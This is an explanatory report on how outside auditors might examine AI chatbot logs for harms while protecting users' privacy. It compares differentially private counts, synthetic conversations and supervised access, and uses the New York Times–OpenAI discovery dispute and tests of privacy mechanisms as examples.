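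The attack failed partly because Urania sometimes named a disease that no conversation in the cluster had mentioned. Such false summaries would also be a problem for an auditor. If an empty cluster passes the size threshold by chance, the software gives it random keywords, and the language model writes a fluent description of conversations that never took place.

### How a dozen harmful conversations disappear

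Suppose a chatbot has told 12 users to stop taking their prescribed medicine. Suppose also that the private clustering gives these 12 conversations a cluster of their own, which is generous, since clusters in the imitation of Clio averaged about 150. The company uses ε_size = 1 and a threshold of τ = 20. The noise added to the cluster's size is a whole number x with probability

(1 − e^(−1))/(1 + e^(−1)) × e^(−|x|) ≈ 0.46 × e^(−|x|).

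The cluster passes only if the noise is at least 8, which has probability e^(−8)/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 1 in 4,000. A cluster of 17 conversations would pass 3.6% of the time, one of 20 would pass 73% of the time, and one of 25 almost always.

The company could lower the threshold to 5 without changing ε, since the theorem holds for any threshold. The 12 conversations would then nearly always pass, but their description would probably be wrong. At ε_hist = 1, the noise has to hide up to five keywords per conversation, so its standard deviation is about 7 for each count. With 200 keywords on the list, about five unrelated ones would reach a noisy count of 15 or more by chance. The true count for "medicine" is at most 12, so it would be among the top five only about a quarter of the time. At ε_hist = 5, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and "medicine" would stand out, but the total ε at that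 setting is 17.

Rare words have even less chance. When Urania builds its keyword list from the private logs at ε = 1, with five words per conversation and δ = 0.00001, a word is listed only if its noisy count exceeds 55. A slang name for a drug that appeared in only these 12 conversations would make the list less than once in 10,000 runs. A list built from public conversations would avoid this threshold, but it would include the word only if people had used it there too.

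Even a correct description wouldn't reveal the harm. Its keywords might be "medicine", "prescription" and "advice", which would be the same if the chatbot had told all 12 users to keep taking their tablets. Private summaries can show which subjects are common, and might point an auditor to a widespread harm that has its own vocabulary, but they don't reveal what the chatbot asserted or include any episode she could read or link to another log.

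### Synthetic conversations

Synthetic conversations at least look like something an auditor could read. The company trains a language model on its logs under differential privacy, then uses it to generate new conversations. The model can generate any number of them without increasing ε, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, did this with WildChat and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. GPT-4o then sorted the real and synthetic conversations into categories, and the researchers compared each category's share in the two sets. A score of 1 means the shares match exactly, 0 means they are as far from the truth as if every category were equally common, and a negative score is worse still. GPT-4o also rated the texts' coherence.

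| Conversations | Preservation of topic shares | Coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.92 | 4.09 |
| Synthetic, no differential privacy | 0.63 | 3.28 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1,024 | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic, ε = 64 | 0.06 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | −0.46 | 1.63 |

At ε = 3, an auditor would have estimated topic frequencies more accurately by assuming that all topics were equally common than by studying the synthetic conversations. Even at ε = 1,024, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, the text was barely coherent.

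A newer generator would write much better, so these scores shouldn't be taken as a limit on the method. But much of the improvement in fluency would come from the public text the model was first trained on, not from the company's logs. The topic shares would also be easy to fix. Xin and colleagues didn't tell GPT-2 which topics to write about. A company could count the conversations on each topic, add a little noise to the counts, and have the generator produce that many of each. But the auditor would then learn the shares from the noisy counts, and the synthetic conversations would add no further information about them.

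Synthetic details can be worse than no details. In a second experiment, the generator wrote patient profiles to go with questions from a medical exam. A language model answered 69% of the questions correctly with the real profiles, 44% with no profiles, and 42% with synthetic profiles written at ε = 1,024. One profile, written at ε = 3, said a man's physical examination "reveals no abnormalities" and then listed pain throughout his back and limbs and a growth in his abdomen.

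An auditor might read a synthetic conversation in which the chatbot encourages a user to harm himself. The generator may have imitated a real conversation, blended several, drawn on a story in its public training text, or garbled sound advice. If there was at most one real conversation of this kind, differential privacy at ε = 1 ensures that finding the synthetic one multiplies the odds that the real one exists by at most 2.7. An auditor who had thought the chance was 1% should now put it at no more than 2.7%. For the same reason, she can't conclude much from not finding such a conversation.

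The limit is looser for a harm that occurred in thousands of conversations, but a noisy count would measure that harm more accurately than synthetic conversations would. Nobody can look up the original of a synthetic episode either, because there may not be one. Its names, times and commands are invented, so synthetic agent logs couldn't have helped to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

Synthetic conversations are more useful for testing questions in advance. The researchers in Anthropic's pilot had to test theirs on WildChat, which turned out to be too unlike Claude's traffic. Synthetic conversations closer to that traffic might have exposed more of the badly worded questions, and it wouldn't matter that the events in them were invented.

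### Counting harms on an agreed list

If the auditor and the company can agree beforehand on which harms to count, a language model can check each conversation for each one, and the company can release only the totals.

Some companies suppress small totals instead of adding noise. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT use sorts conversations with five classifiers of up to 333 labels each, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. A harm that affected 60 people would therefore not appear. Yet suppression doesn't always hide a small number. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the company withholds the figure for high frustration, anyone can work out that it is one conversation. Noise prevents this subtraction and allows the company to publish small counts, though they are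 inaccurate when the true number is one or two.

Google has used noisy counts since 2025 for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain how the system also prevents Google from seeing the transcripts. The phones of users who have opted in encrypt some of their transcripts and specify which programs may process them. The programs run in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and that can prove which program it is running. A key service in the same kind of hardware releases the decryption keys only to the approved programs. One of these programs uses a small language model to assign each transcript to a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". Another adds noise to the counts, and only the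 noisy counts leave the hardware.

The noise hides any one user's effect on the counts, so analysts can change the question without weakening the privacy guarantee. An AI company could use the same design to let an auditor write her own questions and run them on the original logs. She would no longer depend on the company's classifier, and neither she nor the company's analysts would need to read any conversations.

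But an audit would need more proof than the hardware now provides. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that the list of approved steps doesn't fix the model's instructions, because privacy doesn't depend on them. Those instructions do affect an audit's accuracy, so an auditor would want proof that the hardware had used her instructions and her chosen model. She would also want separate evidence that the company had supplied all the relevant logs.

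Lagzdin and Ramage give ε = 1 per user for the Recorder counts, but the system described by Cheu and colleagues treats each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee for a whole user over a week depends on how often the phone uploads. Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through the timing of programs or the length of encrypted data. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another design that combines such hardware with cryptography so that privacy depends less on any single safeguard.

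### How questions use up the privacy budget

Every new count from the same logs adds to the total ε. Suppose the company allows a total of ε = 1 for a set of logs that contains 100 cases of some harm, and the auditor divides that ε equally among her questions.

| Number of questions | ε for each | Standard deviation of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 28 |
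| 100 | 0.01 | 141 |

With 20 questions, she can still tell that the harm is real and roughly how common it is, but with 100 she can't distinguish it from zero. If the company accepts a failure margin of one in a million, it can use normally distributed noise, which reduces the last figure to about 53.

Releasing related counts together uses much less of the privacy budget than releasing them separately. If each conversation gets exactly one label from a list, adding or removing a conversation changes only one count, so the company can release all the counts at ε = 1 with noise of standard deviation 1.4 in each. The standard deviation rises to about 7 if a conversation can have up to five labels. If the guarantee covers single conversations, new logs have their own privacy budget. But if it covers users, weekly counts at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52 over a year for someone who uses the chatbot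 every week.

Synopsis, the system for journalists studying WhatsApp messages, lets them ask whether a count exceeds a threshold. Xiao and colleagues explain that such a question uses up ε only when the answer is yes. The mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and 4/ε to each count. An auditor could therefore monitor a thousand possible harms and use up ε only on those that set off an alarm. But at ε = 1, the largest of a thousand noise values would typically be about 25, so she would need a threshold of perhaps 50 to avoid false alarms, and a harm with three cases would almost never reach it. Synopsis also keeps a copy of the data with noise added to every message, which journalists can query without limit. Answers from this copy are less accurate and tend to be overestimates, and Xiao and colleagues built Synopsis to detect trends, not rare messages.

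A fixed budget also makes it hard to follow up on a surprising result. If the count for encouragement of self-harm is high, the auditor will want to know how old the users were and what the chatbot had said earlier, and each further count uses more ε. Google's key service can also limit how often each upload contributes to a result, and the limit is one in the example from Cheu and colleagues. An auditor should keep part of the budget in reserve when agreeing on the list of harms, because a harm discovered in March may have begun in conversations from January.

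## Giving auditors supervised access to the original logs

A company can also leave the conversations intact and control who reads them, where, and what the readers can take with them. An auditor then sees the exact wording, and when a count surprises her, she can read the conversations behind it without using up any ε. Users lose the mathematical guarantee, because their protection now depends on people following the rules. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked in roughly this way at OpenAI, but they read the logs of AI agents on test tasks, not the public's conversations.

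### Removing identifiers first

Before showing logs to outsiders, companies usually remove names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. Xin and colleagues measured how much an attacker can still learn after a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure has removed identifiers from patient profiles taken from a medical exam. They split each profile into single claims and gave the attacker reworded versions of three, similar to what an acquaintance might know about someone's social life or lost job. Search software picked the cleaned profile that best matched these clues, and a language model compared it with the original. By this measure, about 74% of the original information could still be inferred.

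An attacker wouldn't necessarily identify 74% of patients. The clues came from the profile itself, so they always had a match in the collection, whereas a real acquaintance knows many things that a patient never typed. Anyone who found the right profile would naturally learn most of what was in it, because the tool was never meant to delete symptoms, but it is worrying that finding the profile required no name.

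Chat histories may reveal more, because people add to them for months. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age bracket and gender. Of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages that a language model flagged for explicit statements about the donor's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, to infer each donor's traits from the remaining messages.

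The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 combines the share of a group that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. Some of the success with country may come from town names left in the text. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed names and places, but in their methods section they use the name-finding software only to count disclosures.

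The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical topics as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It labelled half the women as men, got the country wrong for about half the Pakistani donors, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot fails older users therefore can't rely on ages inferred from the text, and may need the company to attach an age bracket to each log, which makes the user slightly easier to identify.

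Correctly guessing a user's country, gender and age bracket also doesn't identify them, since millions of people would still match in a country like India. Adding a job, a town or a project can narrow the match to one person, which is how researchers traced some of the scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed. Removing identifiers makes a reader less likely to recognise someone by accident, but it doesn't make the logs safe to give to anyone who asks.

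### Twenty million conversations for a copyright case

A lawsuit led to what appears to be the largest transfer of chatbot conversations to outsiders so far. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers joined the suit (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The publishers want to prove, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They demanded logs through discovery, the process that lets each side in a US lawsuit demand relevant evidence from the other.

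According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the publishers first wanted 1.4 billion conversations, and by July 2025 they were asking for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifiers removed. The publishers accepted but kept the right to ask for more. In October, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

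In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) argued that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample could support the publishers' claim, and that the publishers conceded this. That would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, still ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she reasoned that conversations containing no news text may still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. On privacy, she relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and a protective order that restricts what the parties may do with evidence.

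District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against relevance. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than the one in a secret-wiretap case OpenAI had cited, because users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily and nobody disputed that it could lawfully keep them. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

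Sampling protects a single conversation better than it protects a person. If OpenAI drew the sample from 20 billion conversations, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. A user with 1,000 conversations then had about a 63% chance of having at least one in the sample.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Judge Wang worked out that this came to over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable", according to a later motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A less redacted version arrived on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. The publishers say it still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which hampered their searches even though they knew exactly which articles they were looking for. Random replacement would leave wrong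 words instead of gaps.

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. The two sides were to agree on how to remove identifiers, according to the order as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. In May OpenAI told the publishers that the larger collection had been available since April 2025 on a machine they could inspect. The publishers replied that this makes no sense, since OpenAI had spent months opposing production of that collection.

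In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it deleted logs it was under orders to keep, replaced about a tenth of the agreed sample with other conversations, and wrongly claimed that it could not search its logs. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

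### How an audit differs from a lawsuit

The publishers could check for copied news articles by searching for their own sentences, but a safety auditor usually has no such text to look for. She is also more likely than the publishers to need private details, such as a user's diagnosis when she is checking medical advice.

A random sample of 20 million conversations would be more than large enough to measure most rates. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would contain about 2,000 harmful conversations, give or take 45. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations would turn up about twice. But a random sample breaks up each user's history, so an auditor would do better with a large random sample for measuring rates and a much smaller set of complete histories for finding patterns that build up over time.

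A court also has powers an auditor lacks. When Judge Wang found that OpenAI's witness had not prepared properly, she ordered him to testify again. An invited auditor can only report that a company did not answer. On the other hand, a lawsuit serves the parties, and much of what they learn stays secret. In the public version of the publishers' motion, many of the passages about what OpenAI could search and what it deleted are blacked out. An audit that kept its main findings secret would be of little use to the public.

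### Where auditors read, and with whose software

Under the strictest arrangement, auditors read the logs in a room on the company's premises, using the company's computers and without their phones. This makes copying difficult, but it also gives the company control over the auditors' work. The publishers inspected OpenAI's training data this way in San Francisco, and complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches in progress, and later erased their programs and results from one of the machines. This is one side's account, and it concerns training data, but the same could happen with logs.

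A secure computing environment lets auditors work remotely. They log in to a machine that holds the text, run their own programs on it, and can't download anything without approval, although someone could still photograph the screen. The host also has to record what the auditors open to detect misuse, such as an auditor looking up a neighbour. If the company is the host, those records would show it what the auditors suspect. An independent host, such as a university data centre, could keep the records and give the company only reports of misuse. The terms should specify which software the auditors may install, commit the host to backing up their work, and say who may interrupt a search.

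Having the company run the searches would expose fewer conversations. OpenAI offered to do this for the publishers, but the National Law Review notes that such an offer also shifts control, because if one side owns the tools and decides what counts as a match, the other can't check whether the results are complete or test a different explanation. An auditor has the same problem, so even if the company's engineers run the searches, she needs to choose the classifier and see some of the conversations it rejects.

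Only a few people should read the logs. The company or the host can check these readers' backgrounds, employers and security training, and their contracts can set penalties for disclosure. A reader who recognises a user should stop and pass the log to a colleague. Confidentiality terms work best if they cover users' details and real security secrets but leave the auditor free to publish unflattering conclusions.

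Auditors can also inspect only logs that still exist. According to the publishers, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable form for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for storage. For part of 2025, a court order required it to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, but that duty ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). An auditor who arrives three months after a complaint may find that the conversation is gone. Keeping every log in case of an audit would create its own privacy risk, so the company and the auditor could instead agree to preserve a sample and set a date for deleting it.

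OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it was developing encryption on users' devices that would prevent even OpenAI from reading their conversations. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases might reach a small team of human reviewers. If a company adopts such a design, an outside auditor could read only those cases and whatever users donate, which would make it much harder to find problems the automated systems missed.

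### What leaves the room

Auditors need to take some material away with them, and someone has to check it for private details first. If the company makes the redactions, it can remove embarrassing findings along with identifying details. One remedy is to allow redactions only for listed reasons, such as protecting a user's identity or withholding a method of attack, send disagreements to a neutral reviewer, and publish the number of redactions made for each reason. Auditors can often paraphrase the user's messages and quote only the chatbot, although the chatbot's replies may repeat what the user wrote.

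Differential privacy works well for the figures an auditor publishes. Suppose an audit of a million conversations, with at most one per user, finds that 90 of 1,090 flagged conversations were harmful. If the auditor publishes those exact counts, users get no differential privacy guarantee. If she splits a privacy budget of ε = 1 equally between the two counts, she adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 to each, which is too little to change her conclusion.

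This guarantee protects users from readers of the report, but not from the auditors, who have seen the text. It also doesn't cover quoted or paraphrased episodes, because an episode appears in the report only if the conversation happened. The report therefore should not be described as differentially private when only its tables are.

### Laws that might require access

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act allows vetted researchers to obtain non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and study systemic risks to society. They apply through a national regulator, and the company can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets.

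This law doesn't fit chatbots well. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine if the Commission designates it. Even then, a company could argue that research on search results doesn't require access to people's conversations about their illnesses.

The EU's AI Act gives its powers mainly to authorities. The Commission can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, and makers of the most capable ones must report serious incidents. Authorities can also ask for the automatically generated logs of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Those logs record events and need not contain whole conversations, and ordinary chatbots are not usually classed as high-risk. None of these provisions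 entitles an outside researcher to read chats.

US state laws on AI safety rely mostly on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. From July 2027, California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, without including any personal information.

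State investigators can subpoena a company's records, and a court can narrow or enforce the subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), for example, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the July attack on Hugging Face. Regulators, prosecutors and parties to a lawsuit are therefore best placed to get logs from an unwilling company. An independent safety auditor generally needs the company's consent or an appointment by someone with legal powers.

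### Whether users would accept it

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their finances. Each person then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, from a hospital to a large technology company, and the purpose, from advertising to studying the risks of AI to society.

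Consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal information affected how appropriate people in the survey found the sharing, but the recipient and purpose had no detectable effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that users will welcome her because her purpose is good. The scenarios didn't vary where the recipient read the conversations or under what supervision, so the survey didn't test whether supervised access in a locked room would reassure people.

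Asking users for consent works for donated logs, but it would bias a search of all traffic, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to read a consent form carefully. A company could let users opt out of outside audits and publish how many did, which would at least show how large the gap in the data might be.

Supervised access also carries a risk of misuse and leaks. Tran and colleagues mention that a chatbot provider, WotNot, left more than 340,000 private chat logs exposed in an unprotected cloud system in 2024. Storing the original logs in more places creates more ways for them to leak, and a leak can't be reversed. Text randomised at a small ε stays protected even after a leak, whereas confidentiality terms only allow people to be punished if they are caught breaking them.

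However, supervised reading can expose far fewer people. In the example of a million conversations, auditors with a good classifier open 1,090, or about one in 900, and only a handful of people see them. If the logs were instead released with whole conversations protected at ε = 1, somebody would have to check about 728,000 originals to find the same 90 cases. A release that stays readable, at ε = 13 per token, would reveal about 90% of the words in all one million conversations.

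### A staged procedure

A company and an auditor could combine private statistics with supervised reading, so that most conversations stay closed and the auditor still reads the ones that matter. For the same million conversations, with at most one per user, it might work like this:

1. **Agree on the scope.** The two sides list the harms, choose the period, and freeze a copy of the logs with a date for its deletion. The auditor tests her questions and her classifier on public conversations.
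2. **Count privately.** Software runs the classifier on the intact logs and releases five noisy counts, each at ε = 0.2, so each has a standard deviation of about 7. A harm with 100 flags stands out clearly. One with three flags does not, so for the gravest harms the auditor should go on to the next step whatever the count.
3. **Read the flagged cases.** Vetted readers open the 1,090 flagged conversations in a secure environment, with names and contact details masked. At five minutes each this takes 91 hours, or 182 if two people read every case independently.
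4. **Look for what the classifier missed.** The readers also open the 2,000 conversations that came closest to being flagged, which takes another 167 hours. Some of the ten missed cases may be here. A smaller random sample may also reveal a common harm that nobody had put on the list.
5. **Open more only for a stated reason.** To judge a case, a reader may need the user's earlier conversations or a masked detail. She writes down why, and a second person approves the request. If a user seems to be in danger now, the company has to act, because the auditor doesn't know who the user is.
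6. **Publish.** The auditor releases corrected counts with noise, drawn from a part of the privacy budget that she has kept back, and descriptions of episodes that a neutral reviewer has checked for identifying details.

If the company allows ε = 1 in total, the five counts in the second step would use all of it. The auditor could ask for four counts and keep ε = 0.2 for the final figures, or agree on a larger total at the start. She could also keep the early counts inside the secure environment, where they need no noise because the readers are about to see the text anyway, and use the whole privacy budget for the figures she publishes. Those figures would be more accurate, but outsiders would learn nothing until the reading is finished.

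## Testing a release before it is handed over

A company that would rather release randomised text than let auditors read the originals can test the release first. The company and the auditor hide known harmful episodes in the logs, see how many the auditor can still find after randomisation, and then attack the same output in the way a snooper would.

Testing can weaken privacy. If the auditor receives one randomised copy of the real logs for testing and a freshly randomised copy later, their ε values add up. Early trials should therefore use public conversations. For the final test, the company randomises the real logs once and, if the result passes, releases that same output without the inserted conversations. Until the release, the auditor works in a secure environment so that a failed version never gets out.

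### Hiding episodes in the logs

1. A third party that neither side controls writes 300 episodes for each kind of harm, from single phrases to patterns spread over several conversations. For each episode it also writes a harmless twin that differs as little as possible.
2. The company fixes its mechanism and ε. The third party then inserts the episodes and twins at random places in a copy of the logs, keeps the list, and watches the company run the mechanism.
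3. The auditor searches the output. She knows the mechanism and ε, but not how many episodes there are or where. She may flag only a set number of conversations, say 2,000 per million, because otherwise she could find every episode by flagging everything.
4. A second team searches the intact text under the same rules. If it finds 270 of 300 episodes and the auditor finds 90, the randomisation probably accounts for the gap of 180, and the other 30 were too hard to find anyway.

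The twins test whether the auditor can judge an episode, not just find it. Suppose each pair differs in one word, such as "It is not safe to drive" and "It is quite safe to drive", and she guesses whenever that word has been replaced. Under uniform replacement with a vocabulary of 50,000, she would judge about 95% of replies correctly at ε = 13 per token, 65% at ε = 10 and 50% at ε = 1, the rate expected from guessing alone.

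Invented episodes may be easier to find than real ones. Someone inventing a chatbot reply that encourages self-harm tends to make the encouragement explicit, while a real chatbot may only agree a little too warmly. If a language model writes the episodes, they may also share a style that the auditor's software can detect. The harmless twins can also reveal this problem, because software that reacts to the style will flag them as well. Episodes from logs that users have donated would be more realistic. The company could also use cases that its own reviewers have confirmed, though these are only the cases its classifier found.

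### How many episodes are enough

If the auditor finds all 300 episodes of one kind, she can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, because a true miss rate of 1% would produce this result with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If she misses 10 of the 300, the upper limit is about 5.6%.

The 300 episodes all have to involve the same kind of harm. If the third party spreads them evenly over ten kinds, there are only 30 of each, and finding all 30 shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below about 9.5%. The episodes also have to be different from one another. Inserting one dangerous reply 300 times shows how often the mechanism destroys that reply, but not how often it destroys other replies that give the same bad advice.

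Developers of text mechanisms usually report averages instead, such as overall accuracy or the similarity between original and randomised texts. Both can hide failure on rare harms. Suppose that, in a million conversations, similarity is zero for the 100 harmful ones and 0.90 for the rest. The average is still 0.8999. Similarity can also be high when a text's meaning has been reversed, as with the two replies to the bus driver.

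### Attacking the release

The attackers should know what a real snooper might know. A colleague knows the user's job and town, a husband might guess a sentence his wife typed, and someone who has seen a record of message sizes can look for a conversation with matching lengths. In one attack, the attackers try to find a given person's conversation in the release, and in another they use a language model to try to restore missing details, as in the reconstruction studies described earlier.

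Some apparent leaks will be coincidences. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic text for rare details that also occur in the private data, such as one user's phone number. They withheld a random part of the data from the generator and checked whether details from that part appeared too. In a financial dataset, 271 of 763 matches were what they call phantoms, matches that would have been just as likely if the generator had never seen that user's data.

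The held-back data can also be used to measure leakage. Suppose a coin toss assigns each user either to the generator's half or to the held-back half. If the generator is ε-differentially private for each user, the expected share of matches that come from its half is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Suppose 200 rare details, each from a different user, turn up in the generator's output, and 150 of them come from its half. An expected share of 75% would require ε to be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. After allowing for chance, the formula from Amin and colleagues gives a lower bound on ε of about 0.68 with 95% confidence.

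Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) test randomised text more directly in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*. They show an attacker one rewritten text and two possible originals, and the attacker has to pick the right one. If any two texts count as neighbours, the attacker can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, so the success rate again gives a lower bound on ε. They ran this test 10,000 times for each setting of six mechanisms. Even a perfect score would prove only that ε is at least 7.54, because 10,000 correct guesses can't rule out a very small error rate. Proving with 95% confidence that ε is at least 10 would take about 66,000 correct guesses in a row.

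The mechanisms leaked very different amounts at the same stated ε. One test sentence ended with a plea not to share the writer's name or email address. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the sentence unchanged except for capitalisation, while ADePT returned a string of unrelated words. Much of the difference arises because DP-Prompt counts ε for each token and ADePT counts it for the whole sentence.

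### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

The limit on an auditor's detector applies to a snooper as well, and he can turn it round to measure the privacy loss:

ε ≥ ln(success rate / false-alarm rate).

Suppose an attacker guesses whether a given user's conversations are in the release. He says yes for 20% of the users who are in it and for 0.1% of those who are not. Then ε is at least ln(0.2/0.001) = ln 200, or about 5.3, so a company that had promised ε = 1 for each user would have broken its promise. If the guarantee includes a failure margin δ, the lower bound becomes ln((0.2 − δ)/0.001).

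The formula requires the true rates, which a small test measures poorly. With 1,000 users in the release and 1,000 outside it, the attacker would have 200 successes and one false alarm. Allowing for chance, the true success rate could be as low as 17.6% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 0.56%, so the test proves only that ε is at least about 3.5. With 100,000 users outside the release and 100 false alarms, the bound rises to about 5.0. This calculation suits mechanisms that randomise each text separately. When all the texts go into one generator, one text can affect the results for another, and Amin and colleagues had to prove their bound separately for that case.

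The attack also has to use the same neighbouring relation as the guarantee. If it distinguishes two conversations that differ in 20 tokens, a result of 5.3 doesn't contradict a guarantee of ε = 1 per token, which allows a total of 20. To check a guarantee about users, the testers have to plant and withhold whole users. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), a study of synthetic text, takes this approach.

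### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can show that a company's stated ε is too low but can't show that it is correct. As Ponomareva and colleagues explain, each attack tests one pair of neighbouring datasets and one way of telling them apart. The guarantee has to hold for every pair and every method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, show that the amount of leakage a test detects depends heavily on the attack used. They added 3,000 invented texts, called canaries, to the Enron emails, trained a language model on the combined set and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They kept another 3,000 canaries out of the training data as a control. An earlier method, from *The Canary's Echo* (2025), uses counts of adjacent word pairs in the synthetic text to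 test whether a canary looks more likely. Mitchell and colleagues instead trained a second language model on the synthetic emails and measured how much this raised the probability of each canary. Their method detected far more leakage in the same emails. An auditor using only the older method could have approved a release that would fail the newer test.

The choice of canary also affects how much leakage a test finds. The most revealing canaries came from a language model set to choose unlikely words, which produced odd text that still resembled language. In some tests with differentially private training, only these canaries showed a leak that the researchers considered significant. Canaries should be unusual because the aim is to find the worst case. A company therefore needs a separate set of inserted harmful episodes for the usefulness test, and these should be as ordinary as real ones.

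Different attacks also detect different leaks. Li and colleagues tried to match altered sentences to their originals in two ways, by asking a language model and by comparing embeddings. When a mechanism turned "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" into "moving from india to salt washing", the language model picked the right original but the embedding comparison did not. The reverse happened with another sentence.

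A third kind of test looks for traces of meaning that remain in cleaned text. In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) check whether a cleaned text is still closer to an uncleaned reference text than to the cleaned version of that reference. They ran four standard tools for removing personal data on 1,841 emails mentioning Ken Lay, Enron's chairman, and then applied the test. Three tools had left his name in some emails, and the fourth had removed it from the emails in question but left facts that identified him. Bissias and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic and say that passing it is not an unconditional guarantee.

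Kifer and colleagues advise auditors that confidence in a system should come mainly from a mathematical proof, with tests and code reviews used to catch mistakes in the proof or differences between the proof and the program. An auditor should therefore ask for the proof and the code before running any attack. Mitchell and colleagues say that low measured leakage is necessary but often not sufficient.

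### Published proofs that were wrong

Privacy proofs can also be wrong, and ADePT's confused two ways of measuring distance. ADePT turns each sentence into a vector of n numbers, limits the vector's length to C, and adds Laplace noise scaled to 2C, the largest possible straight-line distance between two such vectors. But Laplace noise has to be scaled to the sum of the differences in all n numbers, which can reach 2C√n. Habernal gives the example of (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3). Both vectors are shorter than C, but their differences add up to 8C/3. In his simulation with 32 numbers per vector and realistic lengths, almost every pair of sentences differed by more than the noise allowed for.

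DPText, a method for turning text into private lists of numbers, failed because of a mistake in generating the noise. Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, became suspicious because DPText's results looked too good for such a low ε. The designers used a formula meant for random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, but gave it numbers between 0 and 1. For half of these, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, and for the rest it gives only positive noise. An output of 0.1 is then possible if the original value was 0 but impossible if it was 1, so the method does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

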